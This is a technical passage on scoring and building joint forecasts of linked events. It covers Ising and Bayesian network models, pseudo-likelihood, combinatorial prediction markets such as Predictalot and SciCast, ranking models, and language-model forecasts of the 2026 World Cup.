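*BIRD* and *LEAP* both use a graph to link pieces of evidence to a single question, not to link the outcomes of many questions. When several options can be true at once, *LEAP* updates each one separately, so it can't represent that two of them tend to occur together.

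### Copying a joint distribution

A language model could also answer questions about a complete joint distribution that it is given. Pournemat, Rezaei and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Under Uncertainty*, tested six models on this task. They gave the models the number of times each of 12 to 54 combinations of variable values had occurred, so the right answers were known exactly and the models didn't have to forecast anything.

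All six models converted the counts into joint probabilities almost perfectly, since this only requires dividing by the total. Conditional probabilities were harder. In one prompt, the first variable was A in 30 of 60 cases, spread over six combinations. To find how the third variable is distributed given A, a model has to add the counts of those six combinations in pairs, which gives 15, 9 and 6 cases, or 50%, 30% and 20%. With 54 combinations, the smallest Llama model's conditional distributions had an average total variation distance of 0.20 from the correct ones, compared with 0.016 for GPT-4.1-mini.

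Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1-mini drew samples that matched the joint distribution more closely than those from Python's random number generator, and more closely than independent random draws should. For example, 84 independent draws from twelve equally likely outcomes differ from the true distribution by about 0.14 on average. The models' samples were correlated, as if each draw helped to balance the ones before it. When GPT-4.1-mini had to produce one sample per prompt, it mostly chose common outcomes and almost never rare ones. None of the models sampled well from conditional distributions.

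A list of election scenarios made this way could leave out the upsets that a joint forecast should include. A Bayesian network avoids the problem because the language model only supplies the tables, and an ordinary random number generator draws the scenarios.

### Links without arrows

Some links have no natural direction. Michigan and Wisconsin tend to vote alike, but neither result comes before the other. A pairwise model, or Ising model, has one parameter h_i for each event and one parameter J_ij for each pair. With x_i equal to 1 if event i happens and 0 if not, the probability of a complete outcome is

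$$P(x)=\frac1Z\exp\Big(\sum_i h_i x_i+\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}x_ix_j\Big).$$

A positive J_ij makes events i and j more likely to happen together. Fifty states need 50 + 1,225 = 1,275 parameters. The normalising constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is the sum of the exponential over all possible outcomes, which for fifty states has about 10¹⁵ terms. Z can be computed efficiently when the graph is simple enough, for instance when it has no loops, but no efficient exact method is known for the general case.

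With three states, Z is easy to compute. If every h is −1.017 and every J is 1.247, Z is 5.44. The party then has a 0.6 chance of winning each state and a 0.45 chance of winning both states in any pair, as in forecast B. Its chance of winning all three is 0.366, slightly less than B's 0.378, because the pairwise model has no separate parameter for triples.

These parameters would be hard to ask for directly. For example, h is negative even though the party is the favourite in every state, because h describes the party's 27% chance of winning a state when it loses the other two. In practice a program has to fit the parameters to stated probabilities for single events and pairs, or to trades, as one design for combo markets does.

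### Scoring without the normalising constant

The log score of a pairwise model requires Z. Pseudo-likelihood, which the statistician Julian Besag introduced in 1975, does not. It adds up the log probability of each event given the results of all the others:

$$\sum_i \ln P(x_i\mid \text{all other results}).$$

To compute one term, you compare the actual outcome with the outcome in which only event i is reversed. Both probabilities contain the same Z, which cancels. In a pairwise model, the chance that event i happens given the others is

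$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-h_i-\sum_{j\ne i}J_{ij}x_j\big)},$$

so a score for fifty states takes fifty short sums. If the party wins all three states in the example above, each term is ln 0.814, and the score is −0.62. The ordinary log score is ln 0.366 = −1.01. The two are on different scales, so a tester has to use the same rule for every forecast.

Pseudo-likelihood is a proper score because each term is a log score for one event, which rewards an honest answer. Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry (2012), in *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces*, show that it is strictly proper if every complete outcome has a positive probability. The conditional probabilities then determine the relative probabilities of any two outcomes that differ in a single event. Any outcome can be turned into any other by changing one event at a time, so the conditional probabilities determine the relative probabilities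 of all outcomes. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, this determines the probabilities themselves. The same argument works if each term uses the Brier score instead of the log score.

Without this condition, different forecasts can get the same pseudo-likelihood. For example, if two states always vote the same way, each result is certain given the other, so a forecaster who gives the party a 10% chance of winning both gets the same perfect pseudo-likelihood as one who gives it a 90% chance.

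Strong links cause trouble even when nothing is certain. Suppose the truth and a forecast for two states are as follows.

| Result | True probability | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Party wins both | 0.784 | 0.49 |
| Party loses both | 0.196 | 0.49 |
| Party wins only the first | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Party wins only the second | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The forecast gives the party an even chance in each state when its real chance is 79%. The correct forecast's expected lead reaches two standard deviations after about 34 elections with the log score and about 230 with pseudo-likelihood. Pseudo-likelihood is good for testing whether states tend to vote alike but poor for testing which party is likely to win them, which usually matters more in a national election.

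### Scores for small groups

Pseudo-likelihood is a composite score. Composite scores add up proper scores for chosen parts of the joint forecast, such as each pair of events. Dawid and Musio (2014) explain in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* that such a sum is always proper. It is strictly proper if each part's score is strictly proper and the parts together determine the whole joint distribution.

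Probabilities for pairs generally don't determine the whole joint distribution. Forecast B and the pairwise model above agree on every pair, so they tie on any score for pairs, although they disagree about a sweep. If the tester allows only pairwise models and the true distribution is also pairwise, the pairs do determine the whole distribution. But computing a pairwise model's probability for two states alone requires summing over all possible results in the other 48, which is as hard as computing Z. Scoring each pair given the other 48 results avoids this sum, because only the pair's four possible outcomes have to be compared.

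A tester could also skip the graph and ask a language model for a party's chance of winning each state given the results in all the others. For fifty states, that takes only fifty questions. But unlike answers from the tree method, these answers may not fit any joint forecast. Suppose a model gives event A an 80% chance if B happens and 20% if it doesn't. The odds of A are then 16 times as high if B happens. In any joint forecast, the odds of B must also be 16 times as high if A happens. If the model gives B a 60% chance if A happens and 40% if it doesn't, the odds are only 2.25 times as high, so no joint forecast fits. The tester could still compute the pseudo-likelihood, but it wouldn't be a score for any joint forecast.

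### When the graph is wrong

Nafar and colleagues gave the models the published graphs. In a real forecast, someone also has to choose the arrows, and *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025) presents a method in which language models propose them, with or without data. A mistake here is more serious than a mistake in a table. Let p be the true distribution, r the forecast, and p_G the forecast with the same graph as r but with every table exactly right. The expected loss in log score then has two parts:

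$$E[\ln p-\ln r]=E[\ln p-\ln p_G]+\sum_i\sum_u p(u)\,D_{iu}.$$

Better tables can reduce the second part to zero but have no effect on the first.

Suppose forecast B is true, but the forecaster draws a chain, in which each state depends only on the one before it. The correct tables give the party a 0.6 chance in the first state, then 0.75 after a win and 0.375 after a loss. The chain then has the right probability for every state and the right joint probability for every pair of neighbours. But the correlation between any two states should be 0.375, however far apart they are. In the chain, only neighbours have that correlation, and it is multiplied by 0.375 with each further step, so states ten steps apart are practically independent.

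| Graph, with correct tables | Chance of winning all three states | Unavoidable loss in log score, three states | Standard deviation of states won, out of fifty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arrows | 0.216 | 0.18 | 3.5 |
| Chain | 0.338 | 0.04 | 5.1 |
| National mood | 0.378 | 0 | 15.2 |

The chain looks nearly as good as the true graph with three states, but with fifty it gives a landslide in either direction almost no probability. Scoring each table separately would not reveal the problem, since each table is correct. The tester has to check events that the graph doesn't link directly, for instance by comparing how often distant states vote alike with how often the network predicts they will.

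Another check is to ask the forecaster for a probability that the graph already implies. In the chain, the first state's result is irrelevant to the third once the second is known, so the party's chance of winning the third state after winning the first and losing the second is 0.375. Under forecast B it is 0.48. If a language model draws the chain but answers 0.48 when asked directly, its answer contradicts its graph.

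### When direct answers contradict the network

Such contradictions can be very large. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) compares two ways of getting a probability from the same system when it sorts a text into one of 50 labels, grouped into six broad categories. The system could choose among all 50 labels at once, or first give the probability of each category and then of each label within it. The second way amounts to a small Bayesian network with an arrow from category to label.

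For one text, a system called Laya gave the label "distance" a probability of 0.01% when choosing among all the labels. It also gave the category "numeric" a 97% chance and "distance" a 98% chance within that category, which implies a 95% probability for the same label. Whatever the right answer, at least one of these two probabilities is off by 47 percentage points or more. Jev, the commercial model whose answers depended on the order of the questions, gave "distance" 83% directly and 71% by way of the categories. A single text can't show how common such gaps are.

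A network's probability tables define a single joint distribution whatever numbers a model puts in them, so the network's coherence is no evidence that the model's beliefs are consistent. A tester can look for disagreements by computing a probability from the network and comparing it with the model's answer when asked for the same probability in a fresh chat. A suitable prompt is the one Filbry and colleagues used for their questions about world events, which asked only for a single number between 0 and 1.

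If the network's answer differs from the model's direct answer, the network's may not be the better one. *BIRD* and *LEAP* improved on direct answers, but only on one question at a time, and Nafar and colleagues didn't test their networks on future outcomes. To find out which method is better for linked events, a tester could record both forecasts before an election, asking the direct questions in a fixed order, and then compare their log scores on the complete result.

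## Tournament brackets and rankings

The rules of a knockout tournament link its outcomes, because a team can't win the final without winning its semi-final. In March 2010, Yahoo opened a play-money market called Predictalot on the US college basketball tournament. With 64 teams and 63 games, the tournament had 2⁶³ possible brackets, and people could bet on almost any feature of the complete bracket. Decision Science News' *Predict a lot (and that’s an understatement)* called it probably the largest prediction market in history.

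### Pricing bets by sampling brackets

The computer scientist David Pennock led the team behind Predictalot. Pennock (2010) gave two sample bets in *announcing Predictalot! (and we mean alot)*: that Duke would advance further than UNC, and that the name of every final four team would start with U. Users staked points and could sell their bets while games were in progress.

Bookmakers usually manage bets on different tournament outcomes separately. *Pricing Combinatorial Markets for Tournaments* (Chen, Goel and Pennock, 2008) points out that a large bet on Duke to win the title then leaves Duke's first-round odds unchanged. Predictalot instead used the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), so all its prices were meant to come from a single joint forecast. Calculating an exact price would have required a sum over all 9.2 × 10¹⁸ brackets.

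Predictalot estimated prices by importance sampling, according to the abstract of a talk by Pennock in NYU's *Colloquium Details* (2010). In this method, a program draws brackets at random from some simple distribution g, such as one that decides each game separately. To correct for the difference between g and the market's forecast, the program gives each bracket ω a weight of e^{q(ω)/b}/g(ω), where q(ω) is the number of shares sold that pay out in that bracket. The estimated price of a bet is the fraction of the total weight held by brackets where the bet wins.

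Estimating prices from sampled brackets works well for likely events. With 10,000 equally weighted brackets, the price of an even bet has a standard error of half a percentage point. But a bet with a true price of 1 in 10,000 would win in about one sampled bracket, so the error would be as large as the price. Unequal weights make the estimates worse, because a few heavy brackets dominate the total.

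According to the abstract, the market maker's losses also have a constant limit. If prices are exact and all outcomes start out equally likely, that limit is b × 63 ln 2, or about 44b. Hanson's warning that traders can exploit approximate prices applies here, but Yahoo could accept that risk because the market used play money.

### Why exact prices are hard to compute

In a new market, every bracket has the same price, so the price of a bet is the share of brackets in which it wins. Computing the price therefore means counting those brackets. Counting problems like this belong to a class called #P, in which the task is to find how many solutions exist, whereas in NP it is only to decide whether there is one. #P-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem in #P, and no fast method is known for any of them.

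Chen, Fortnow and colleagues proved that LMSR pricing is #P-hard even when the market allows only simple bets, such as "horse 1 finishes first". They did this by turning a counting problem known to be hard into a pricing problem.

Suppose three horses race, and each can finish in only two places: first or second for horse 1, first or third for horse 2, and second or third for horse 3. Two of the six finishing orders meet these constraints. Even with many horses, checking whether any order meets such constraints is easy, but counting the orders that do is #P-hard.

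If a market maker has sold b ln 8 shares of every bet on a marked place and b ln 7 shares of every bet on an unmarked one, the LMSR formula gives each finishing order a weight found by multiplying 8 for each marked place and 7 for each unmarked one. The price of "horse 1 finishes first" is 0.354. In a smaller market without horse 1 and without first place, the price of "horse 2 finishes second" is 0.467. Multiplying the two prices gives 0.165, the probability of the order 1, 2, 3. Dividing that order's weight, 8 × 7 × 8 = 448, by its probability gives the total weight of all six orders, which is 2,711 with unrounded prices.

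The remainder when the total is divided by 7 is the number of orders that fit the marks. An order that fits has a weight of 8³, which leaves a remainder of 1, while the weight of every other order is divisible by 7. The total here is 2,711, which leaves a remainder of 2, so two orders fit. The same method works for n horses, with n − 1 prices and n! + 1 in place of 7, so a fast way to compute exact prices would also be a fast way to count the orders that fit.

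Chen, Fortnow and colleagues proved similar results for bets that one horse beats another and for bets on combinations of yes/no events. The difficulty comes partly from the automated market maker, since a market that only has to match traders who want opposite sides of bets like "horse 1 finishes first" can do so quickly. The team also designed an approximate market maker for rankings whose losses have a guaranteed limit, so approximate prices need not allow unlimited exploitation.

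### A bracket with its arrows reversed

Chen, Goel and Pennock found a set of tournament bets that a computer can price exactly and quickly. These include "team A wins game k", "team A wins game k if it reaches that game" and "team A beats team B if they meet". The method stores the market's joint forecast as a Bayesian network whose arrows run backwards in time, from the final to the semi-finals and on down to the first round.

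A bracket with four teams shows why. A plays B in one semi-final, C plays D in the other, and the winners meet in the final. All eight brackets start with the same price, so each team has a 25% chance of the title. With b at 100 points, a trader buys 100 ln 3, or 110 shares, of "A wins the final". This triples the weight of every bracket that A wins. If P is the bet's current price and the purchase multiplies the weights by m, the cost is

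$$b\ln\big(mP+1-P\big),$$

which here is 100 ln 1.5, or 41 points. A's chance of winning the title rises to 50%, and its chance of winning its semi-final rises from 50% to 67%, although nobody bet on the semi-final.

A second trader buys the same number of shares of "C wins the final", for 29 points. The eight brackets now have the following weights.

| Semi-final winners | Weight if the first team wins the final | Weight if the second team wins the final | Probability of this final |
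|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 3 | 3 | 6/16 |
| A and D | 3 | 1 | 4/16 |
| B and C | 1 | 3 | 4/16 |
| B and D | 1 | 1 | 2/16 |

The two semi-finals are no longer independent, even though they involve different teams. C has a 60% chance of winning its semi-final if A wins the other one and 67% if B does. This is because A and C can't both win the title, so no bracket benefits from both purchases. A network with arrows from the semi-finals to the final would treat the semi-finals as independent and get these prices wrong. The reversed arrows represent the semi-finals as independent only once the winner of the final is known.

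Each permitted bet multiplies the weights by a factor that depends on one game, or on one game and the next game its winner plays. The network already has a table for each such pair of games, so a bet changes numbers in those tables but never requires a new arrow.

With four teams, the network can represent any joint forecast, so it needs as many numbers as a full list. With eight teams it needs 39 numbers where a full list needs 127, and with 64 teams it needs 3,711 where a full list needs about 9.2 × 10¹⁸. Because it uses fewer numbers, the network can't accommodate every bet. In an eight-team bracket, for example, a bet on the winners of two first-round games in opposite halves would link two games that have no arrow between them. Pennock and Xia (2012), in *Price Updating in Combinatorial Prediction Markets with Bayesian Networks*, identified exactly which bets preserve a network's structure,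 for tournaments and for a much wider class of networks. Chen, Goel and Pennock could not handle comparisons such as "Duke will advance further than UNC".

### Removing arbitrage step by step

Another approach is to accept all kinds of bets and let prices be temporarily inconsistent. The market maker runs many small markets with simple prices, then looks for trades that guarantee a profit and makes them itself. Kroer, Dudík and colleagues (2016), in *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming*, illustrate this with two markets, on how many games Duke and Cornell each win. In the 2010 bracket, the two teams could meet only in the fifth round, so at most one of them could win five or more games, but separate markets ignore this limit.

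Suppose traders push the price of "Duke wins at least five" to 0.6 and the price of "Cornell wins at least five" to 0.5, for a total of 1.1. With b at 100 points in each market, the market maker can sell 20.3 shares of each bet to the two small markets. This brings in 21.3 points and lowers the prices to 0.55 and 0.45. At most one of the bets can pay out, so the market maker owes at most 20.3 points and earns at least one. Since it is trading with itself, it keeps a profit that an outside arbitrageur would have taken.

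Miroslav Dudík, Sébastien Lahaie and Pennock built a market maker in 2012 that works from a list of such constraints. Every coherent set of prices satisfies all the constraints. Some incoherent ones do too, but the full range of prices the constraints allow is much easier to work with than the coherent prices alone. Whenever prices violate a constraint, the program makes the corresponding trade. Adding constraints removes more arbitrage, but someone has to derive good ones for each new type of bet. In *A Combinatorial Prediction Market for the U.S. Elections*, Lahaie, Dudík and colleagues describe a public market that used this design for the 2012 presidential, Senate and governors' races. Users could build any of millions of predictions, and their trades provided estimates of both conditional and unconditional probabilities.

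Kroer and colleagues go further by using integer programming, a standard technique for finding the best solution when some quantities must be whole numbers. The coherent prices are the weighted averages of the possible outcomes. Describing these prices completely may take exponentially many constraints, but a short list of rules is usually enough to define the possible brackets if each bet must either win (1) or lose (0).

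The program starts with a few possible outcomes and finds a weighted average of them that is close to the current prices. It then uses an integer-programming solver to find the outcome that would most help bring the average closer, adds it and repeats. Column generation, the method for finding Dutch books, works similarly. Distance is measured to match the market's cost function, so the remaining distance equals the largest profit anyone could guarantee. Each search can take exponential time in the worst case, so the program relies on real tournaments being easier than that. A stopping rule keeps the market maker's losses bounded even if the search ends early.

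Kroer and colleagues tested the method on about 88,000 trades in 5,000 bets from Yahoo's 2010 tournament market. Once the full calculation was fast enough to be practical, its prices were more accurate than those from the constraint method alone. The calculation's first phase, which works out which bets have been logically decided by the games already played, was fast even for the largest problems. Updating prices using only those decided bets improved on the constraint method even when the full calculation was too slow.

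This is good evidence that #P-hardness doesn't rule out useful combinatorial markets, and that removing inconsistencies can improve a forecast. But the test replayed old trades from one tournament. In a live market, traders would have seen different prices and might have bet differently.

### Rankings from a few numbers

A league table or a race ends in a complete ranking. Two old statistical models describe a joint forecast of all possible rankings with very few numbers.

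The Plackett–Luce model gives each team a positive strength w. A team's chance of finishing first is its share of the total strength. The model then removes the winner and repeats the calculation with the remaining teams to fill second place, and so on. Only the ratios of the strengths matter, so twenty teams need nineteen numbers. For two teams, the model reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula, in which A beats B with probability w_A/(w_A + w_B).

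The Mallows model has two parameters, a central ranking and a number φ between 0 and 1. The probability of a ranking is proportional to φᵈ, where d is the number of pairs of teams it orders differently from the central ranking. If φ is near 0, the central ranking is almost certain, and if φ is 1, all rankings are equally likely.

If teams A, B and C have Plackett–Luce strengths of 5, 3 and 2, the probability of the order A, B, C is 5/10 × 3/5 = 0.3. A Mallows forecast with that order as its central ranking and φ = 0.5 gives it a probability of 1/2.625, or 0.381, where 2.625 is the sum of the weights of the six possible orders.

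| Final order | Plackett–Luce probability | Mallows probability | Plackett–Luce log score | Mallows log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.300 | 0.381 | −1.20 | −0.97 |
| A, C, B | 0.200 | 0.190 | −1.61 | −1.66 |
| B, A, C | 0.214 | 0.190 | −1.54 | −1.66 |
| B, C, A | 0.086 | 0.095 | −2.46 | −2.35 |
| C, A, B | 0.125 | 0.095 | −2.08 | −2.35 |
| C, B, A | 0.075 | 0.048 | −2.59 | −3.04 |

Like the score for a path through a tree, the Plackett–Luce score is a sum. It has one term per place, so it is easy to compute even for twenty teams. For the order A, B, C, it is ln 0.5 + ln 0.6 = −1.20.

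Both models are simple because they make strong assumptions. Under Plackett–Luce, A has a 5/7 chance of finishing ahead of C, even after we learn that B came first. In a cycling race, though, a win by one sprinter suggests a flat, fast finish, which should raise the other sprinters' chances of placing well. A forecaster can express this by averaging several Plackett–Luce models, one for each kind of race, just as forecast B averages over a good and a bad national mood.

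### Grading each team's finishing place

Forecasters of tournaments more often publish a table of each team's chance of finishing in each place. Ekstrøm, Ley and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating one-shot tournament predictions*, propose a score for such tables, the tournament rank probability score. Let X_rt be the stated probability that team t finishes in place r or better, and let O_rt be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. With T teams and R possible places,

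$$\text{TRPS}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{R-1}\sum_{r=1}^{R-1}\big(O_{rt}-X_{rt}\big)^2.$$

The tournament rank probability score is the average Brier score over every team and every cutoff, such as "reaches the final" or "reaches the semi-finals". A perfect forecast scores zero. Teams that go out in the same round share a place, so the score also works for knockout tournaments. Unlike the log score, it gives credit for near misses. If a forecaster gave a team a 75% chance of winning and it came second, that 75% counts as an error only at the "wins the tournament" cutoff.

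The score is proper, but it evaluates each team separately. Suppose one forecaster thinks all six orders of three teams are equally likely. Another thinks only the orders ABC, BCA and CAB are possible, each with a one-third chance. Both give every team a one-third chance of every place, so they get the same score of 0.222 whatever happens. But the first forecaster gives A a 50% chance of finishing ahead of B, while the second gives it 67%. The log score on complete rankings distinguishes the two forecasts. If the final order is ABC, it is −1.79 for the first forecaster and −1.10 for the second.

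For the 2018 football World Cup, Ekstrøm and colleagues compared four statistical forecasts with a flat one that gave all 32 teams the same chances. The flat forecast scored 0.120 and the others scored between 0.086 and 0.101, where lower is better. The best forecast used bookmakers' odds, but it came second on a weighted log score of each team's finishing place because it had been too confident about favourites such as Germany. A lead of 0.003 in a single tournament isn't enough to show which model was better.

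In their simulations of a 16-team knockout with moderate differences in strength, a forecaster who knew the teams' true strengths beat the flat forecast in 92% of tournaments. A forecaster who knew only the order of the teams' strengths, and was certain they would finish in that order, did worse than the flat forecast on average.

### Four models, one match at a time

*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) tested four models on all 104 matches of the 48-team tournament. About 24 hours before each kickoff, each model searched the web, gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss after 90 minutes, and could bet up to 100 virtual dollars. After the match, it saw the score and reviewed its forecast. The researchers converted bookmakers' odds into probabilities for comparison.

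| Forecaster | Matches picked correctly | Brier score | Log loss | Return on bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66% | 0.471 | 0.806 | −18% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 0.473 | 0.814 | +8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 0.483 | 0.820 | +4% |
| Grok (Expert Mode) | 68% | 0.471 | 0.803 | +10% |
| Bookmakers | 68% | 0.469 | 0.807 | – |

The Brier scores add up the squared errors for all three results, so a forecast of one-third for each scores 0.667. Log loss is the log score with its sign reversed. Lower is better for both the Brier score and log loss.

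Ding and colleagues emphasize that no model beat the market's Brier score over the whole tournament. The margin was tiny, though, and two models had a slightly better log loss than the market. In the 32 knockout matches, three of the four models also had better Brier scores than the market. It is reasonable to conclude that the best models did about as well as the odds. Much of their accuracy may have come from the odds themselves, since their probabilities had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 with the market's. All four models named the same most likely result in 92% of matches, and in eight matches all four wrongly backed the favourite. Their betting returns differed mainly because of how much they staked and how often they bet against the market. Staking 100 dollars on every favourite would have returned 10%.

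The benchmark is weak evidence of whether a model could forecast the whole tournament in advance. Suppose a team has a 70% chance of winning each of the five knockout matches it needs to take the title. If the matches are independent, its chance of winning all five is 17%. But suppose the team is equally likely to be excellent, winning 90% of such matches, or ordinary, winning 50%. Its average chance per match is still 70%, but its chance of winning all five is 31%. Each win is evidence that the team is excellent, so if it reaches the final, its chance of winning that match has risen to 87%. A model that forecasts one match at a time can pick up this change from the latest odds, but a model that forecasts the complete bracket has to account for it before the tournament starts.

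Adding up the log losses for all 104 matches gives a kind of joint score, because each forecast could take the earlier results into account. Grok's total is 83.5 and the market's is 83.9, so Grok gave the actual sequence of results about one and a half times the probability the market did. But matches on the same day count as independent in this sum. The models also had news about injuries, line-ups and odds that nobody had before the tournament, so the total doesn't measure the quality of a forecast anyone could have made in June.

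### Complete brackets before the first match

Shianifar and Faiud (2026), in *AI World Cup 2026*, asked ten AI assistants to predict the whole tournament in advance: a score for all 72 group matches, the order of every group and a complete knockout bracket. Correct predictions earned points, with bonuses such as 12 points for each finalist and 20 for the champion. GPT-5.5 Thinking won with 744 points and was the only assistant to pick Spain as champion. Spain beat Argentina 1–0 in the final. Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted the most group results correctly, 46 of 72, but came sixth overall.

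The knockout points decided the ranking because they ranged from 0 to 242, while group-match points ranged only from 246 to 270. Shianifar and Faiud attribute this spread to real differences in forecasting the tournament and to the way early mistakes carry through a bracket. But bad forecasts can't explain the scores of zero for Perplexity Pro and Grok. The rules give two points for every team correctly placed in the round of 32. Only 16 of the 48 teams miss that round, so any list of 32 different teams contains at least 16 correct ones and earns at least 32 points. Those two brackets must have been missing or unreadable, or the scoring program must have departed from the published rules, so part of the ranking may reflect formatting.

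Even without this problem, the points would not be a proper score. An assistant that gave France a 25% chance and Spain 20% had to name France, so its bracket would look the same as one from an assistant that was certain of France. Each assistant gave a confidence for every group match but none for the bracket.

Statistical models avoid this by simulating the tournament many times. *Predicting the 2026 FIFA World Cup with Sufficient Dimension Reduction* (2026), which bases its forecast on teams' past ratings, follows the official draw in each simulation and publishes a table of how often each team reaches each stage. The simulations are a full joint forecast, but the table keeps only each team's separate chances. The tournament rank probability score could be used to grade that table, but grading the links between teams' results would require the simulations themselves.

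*LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a proper test with language models. Before the tournament, seven models gave probabilities for the winner of each group, the champion, the top scorer's team and the four semi-finalists. Each model answered with and without web search under each of two kinds of prompt, which made 28 sets of answers. The researchers graded the probabilities for the single-winner questions with the Brier score and log loss, and those for the semi-finalists by their average squared error, which amounts to the tournament rank probability score at a single cutoff.

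The models' final picks were right for 91% of group winners, but all 28 sets of picks had Portugal winning Group K, which Colombia won. Only five sets had Spain as champion, while 18 had France. Ten named all four semi-finalists correctly. Exactly four teams reach the semi-finals, so the teams' stated chances of getting there should have added up to four. In several sets they didn't, which makes those answers incoherent regardless of how the teams' results are linked.

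These were still separate questions about parts of the tournament. The study did not grade a probability for a complete bracket, but it could with a small change. The same seven models also forecast all 104 matches, and in half of those forecasts they had no web search and saw only basic facts such as the teams, stage and venue. If those prompts also listed all the results so far, in an order fixed beforehand, the sum of a model's log scores would grade its joint forecast of the whole World Cup, as it does for a path through a tree.

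## DAGGRE and SciCast: a market that edits one shared network

The rules of a tournament determine which games are linked, so a market maker can build its Bayesian network before trading starts, but political and scientific events have no such rules. From 2011 to 2015, a team at George Mason University ran two public markets that stored a joint forecast of such events as a network and let anyone edit it. DAGGRE covered world events, and its successor, SciCast, covered science and technology. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, funded both.

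The team included Robin Hanson, and the markets implemented his idea that anyone may change any part of a joint forecast and earn the resulting improvement in its log score. Hanson (2016), in *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, presents this as a way to avoid two problems: ordinary markets work badly when each question has few traders, and scoring rules work with a single forecaster but require someone to combine the answers of several.

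Some experimental evidence supports his claim about markets with few traders. In a randomized comparison with over 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions, *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) found that LMSR markets were more accurate than markets that match buyers with sellers. The difference was clearest in markets with few traders.

### One conditional edit

George Mason University's *SciCast crowdsources forecasts on science and technology events and innovations* (2014) uses honeybee losses and cherry production as an example of linked questions. Let B be heavy honeybee losses this winter and A a small cherry crop next summer. Suppose the market probability of B is 40%, and that of A is 50% if B happens and 20% if it doesn't. A trader who thinks the bees matter more raises the probability of A given B from 50% to 70%. With the LMSR constant b at 100 points, the trader's gain in each outcome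 is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one.

| Outcome | Probability before | Probability after | Trader's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy losses, small crop | 0.20 | 0.28 | 33.6 |
| Heavy losses, normal crop | 0.20 | 0.12 | −51.1 |
| No heavy losses, small crop | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0 |
| No heavy losses, normal crop | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0 |

The probability of heavy losses stays at 0.4 because the edit only moves probability between the two outcomes that include heavy losses. An expert on cherries can therefore make this edit without an opinion about bees. The overall probability of a small crop, however, rises from 0.32 to 0.40.

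If 0.7 is right, the trader's expected profit is 8.2 points when losses are heavy and 3.3 points overall. If heavy losses had only a 1% chance, the expected profit would be 0.08 points, but the trader would still have to keep 51 points in reserve. The market therefore gives traders very little reward for knowing what would follow from an unlikely event. A tester who scores a tree of conditional forecasts likewise learns little about the forecasts that depend on such events.

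### A tree of small groups

*Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Sun, Hanson and colleagues, 2012) describes how a program can process such edits without listing every outcome. The program puts linked events into small, overlapping groups and arranges the groups in a tree. Each group has a table of the joint probabilities of its events.

Their example has three yes/no events, with D linked to both E and F. The groups are {D, E} and {D, F}, and

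$$P(D,E,F)=\frac{P(D,E)\,P(D,F)}{P(D)}.$$

The program divides by P(D) because both tables contain the probability of D, which should count only once. In general, the joint probability is the product of the group tables divided by the product of the tables for the events that neighbouring groups share.

Two imaginary traders, Joe and Amy, start with 10 points each. Joe raises the chance of E from 65% to 80%. Amy then raises the chance of D if F doesn't happen from 52% to 70%. Her edit changes the table for {D, F}, where the chance of F stays at 22% and the overall chance of D rises from 58% to 72%. The program then rescales the table that contains D and E to match the new probability of D. This raises the chance of E from 80% to 85%, although Amy did not edit E. In a larger tree, the program would keep passing updates from table to table until neighbouring tables had the same probabilities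 for the events they share.

### How the market prevents bankruptcy

A trader's final holding depends on how the events turn out, and the market must not allow an edit that could take it below zero. After the first edit, Joe will have 10.5 points if E happens and 8.8 if it doesn't. Joe then wants to raise the chance of E in the case where D doesn't happen, which now stands at 59%. If p is the current probability and m is the trader's smallest holding among the outcomes in which the new bet loses, the highest probability the trader can afford is

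$$1-(1-p)\,e^{-m/b}.$$

Here b is 2.17 and m is 8.8, so the limit is 99.3%. Joe chooses 99%, which leaves 0.7 points if neither D nor E happens.

Finding m normally requires checking every outcome, which is easy with only three events. Sun and colleagues showed that holdings split up in the same way as probabilities, so the program can store them in a tree with the same groups. Suppose Joe had also bet on F given D. For each result of D, the program would add his worst result from the bets on E to his worst result from the bets on F. The smaller of the two totals would be his smallest holding. In a long chain of groups, the program passes such minimums from one group to the next.

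This calculation also lets traders make more edits with the same points. For example, if the party has a 0.6 chance of winning each of two states, a trader can link them with two edits, raising the party's chance in the second state to 0.75 given a win in the first and lowering it to 0.375 given a loss. With b at 100, the trader can lose up to 47 points on each edit. A simple market would set aside 94 points, but 47 are enough because only one of the two conditions can happen.

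DAGGRE kept a complete tree for every trader, even though most people bet on only a few questions. SciCast recorded only the events each person had traded. But Laskey, Sun and colleagues (2018) report in *Graphical Model Market Maker for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* that a chain of 20 linked bets by one trader could require a table of over a million entries. When a table became too large, SciCast treated overlapping bets as separate and sometimes refused edits that the trader could have afforded. This rarely happened, so the team never needed to introduce the method it had developed to handle chains efficiently.

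### The largest group sets the limit

The amount of computation depends mainly on the size of the largest group, because each added yes/no event doubles the size of the group's table. In tests on random networks of 30 to 960 events, Sun and colleagues found that the program handled groups of about ten easily but slowed noticeably with groups of about twenty. The total number of events made little difference.

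One part of SciCast's network linked eighteen questions about the environment, including the extent of Arctic sea ice, the sardine catch, the number of sea lions and the spread of a beetle that kills ash trees. A full joint distribution over these questions would have required more than 200 billion probabilities, while this part of the network required about 1,500. Its largest group had four questions.

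The groups also limited edits, because a trader could change the chance of one event given another only if some group contained both. For example, SciCast had separate questions on how a UN biodiversity report would describe ecological footprints and water quality. The network connected these questions only through others, so no trader could edit one given the other without first changing the network.

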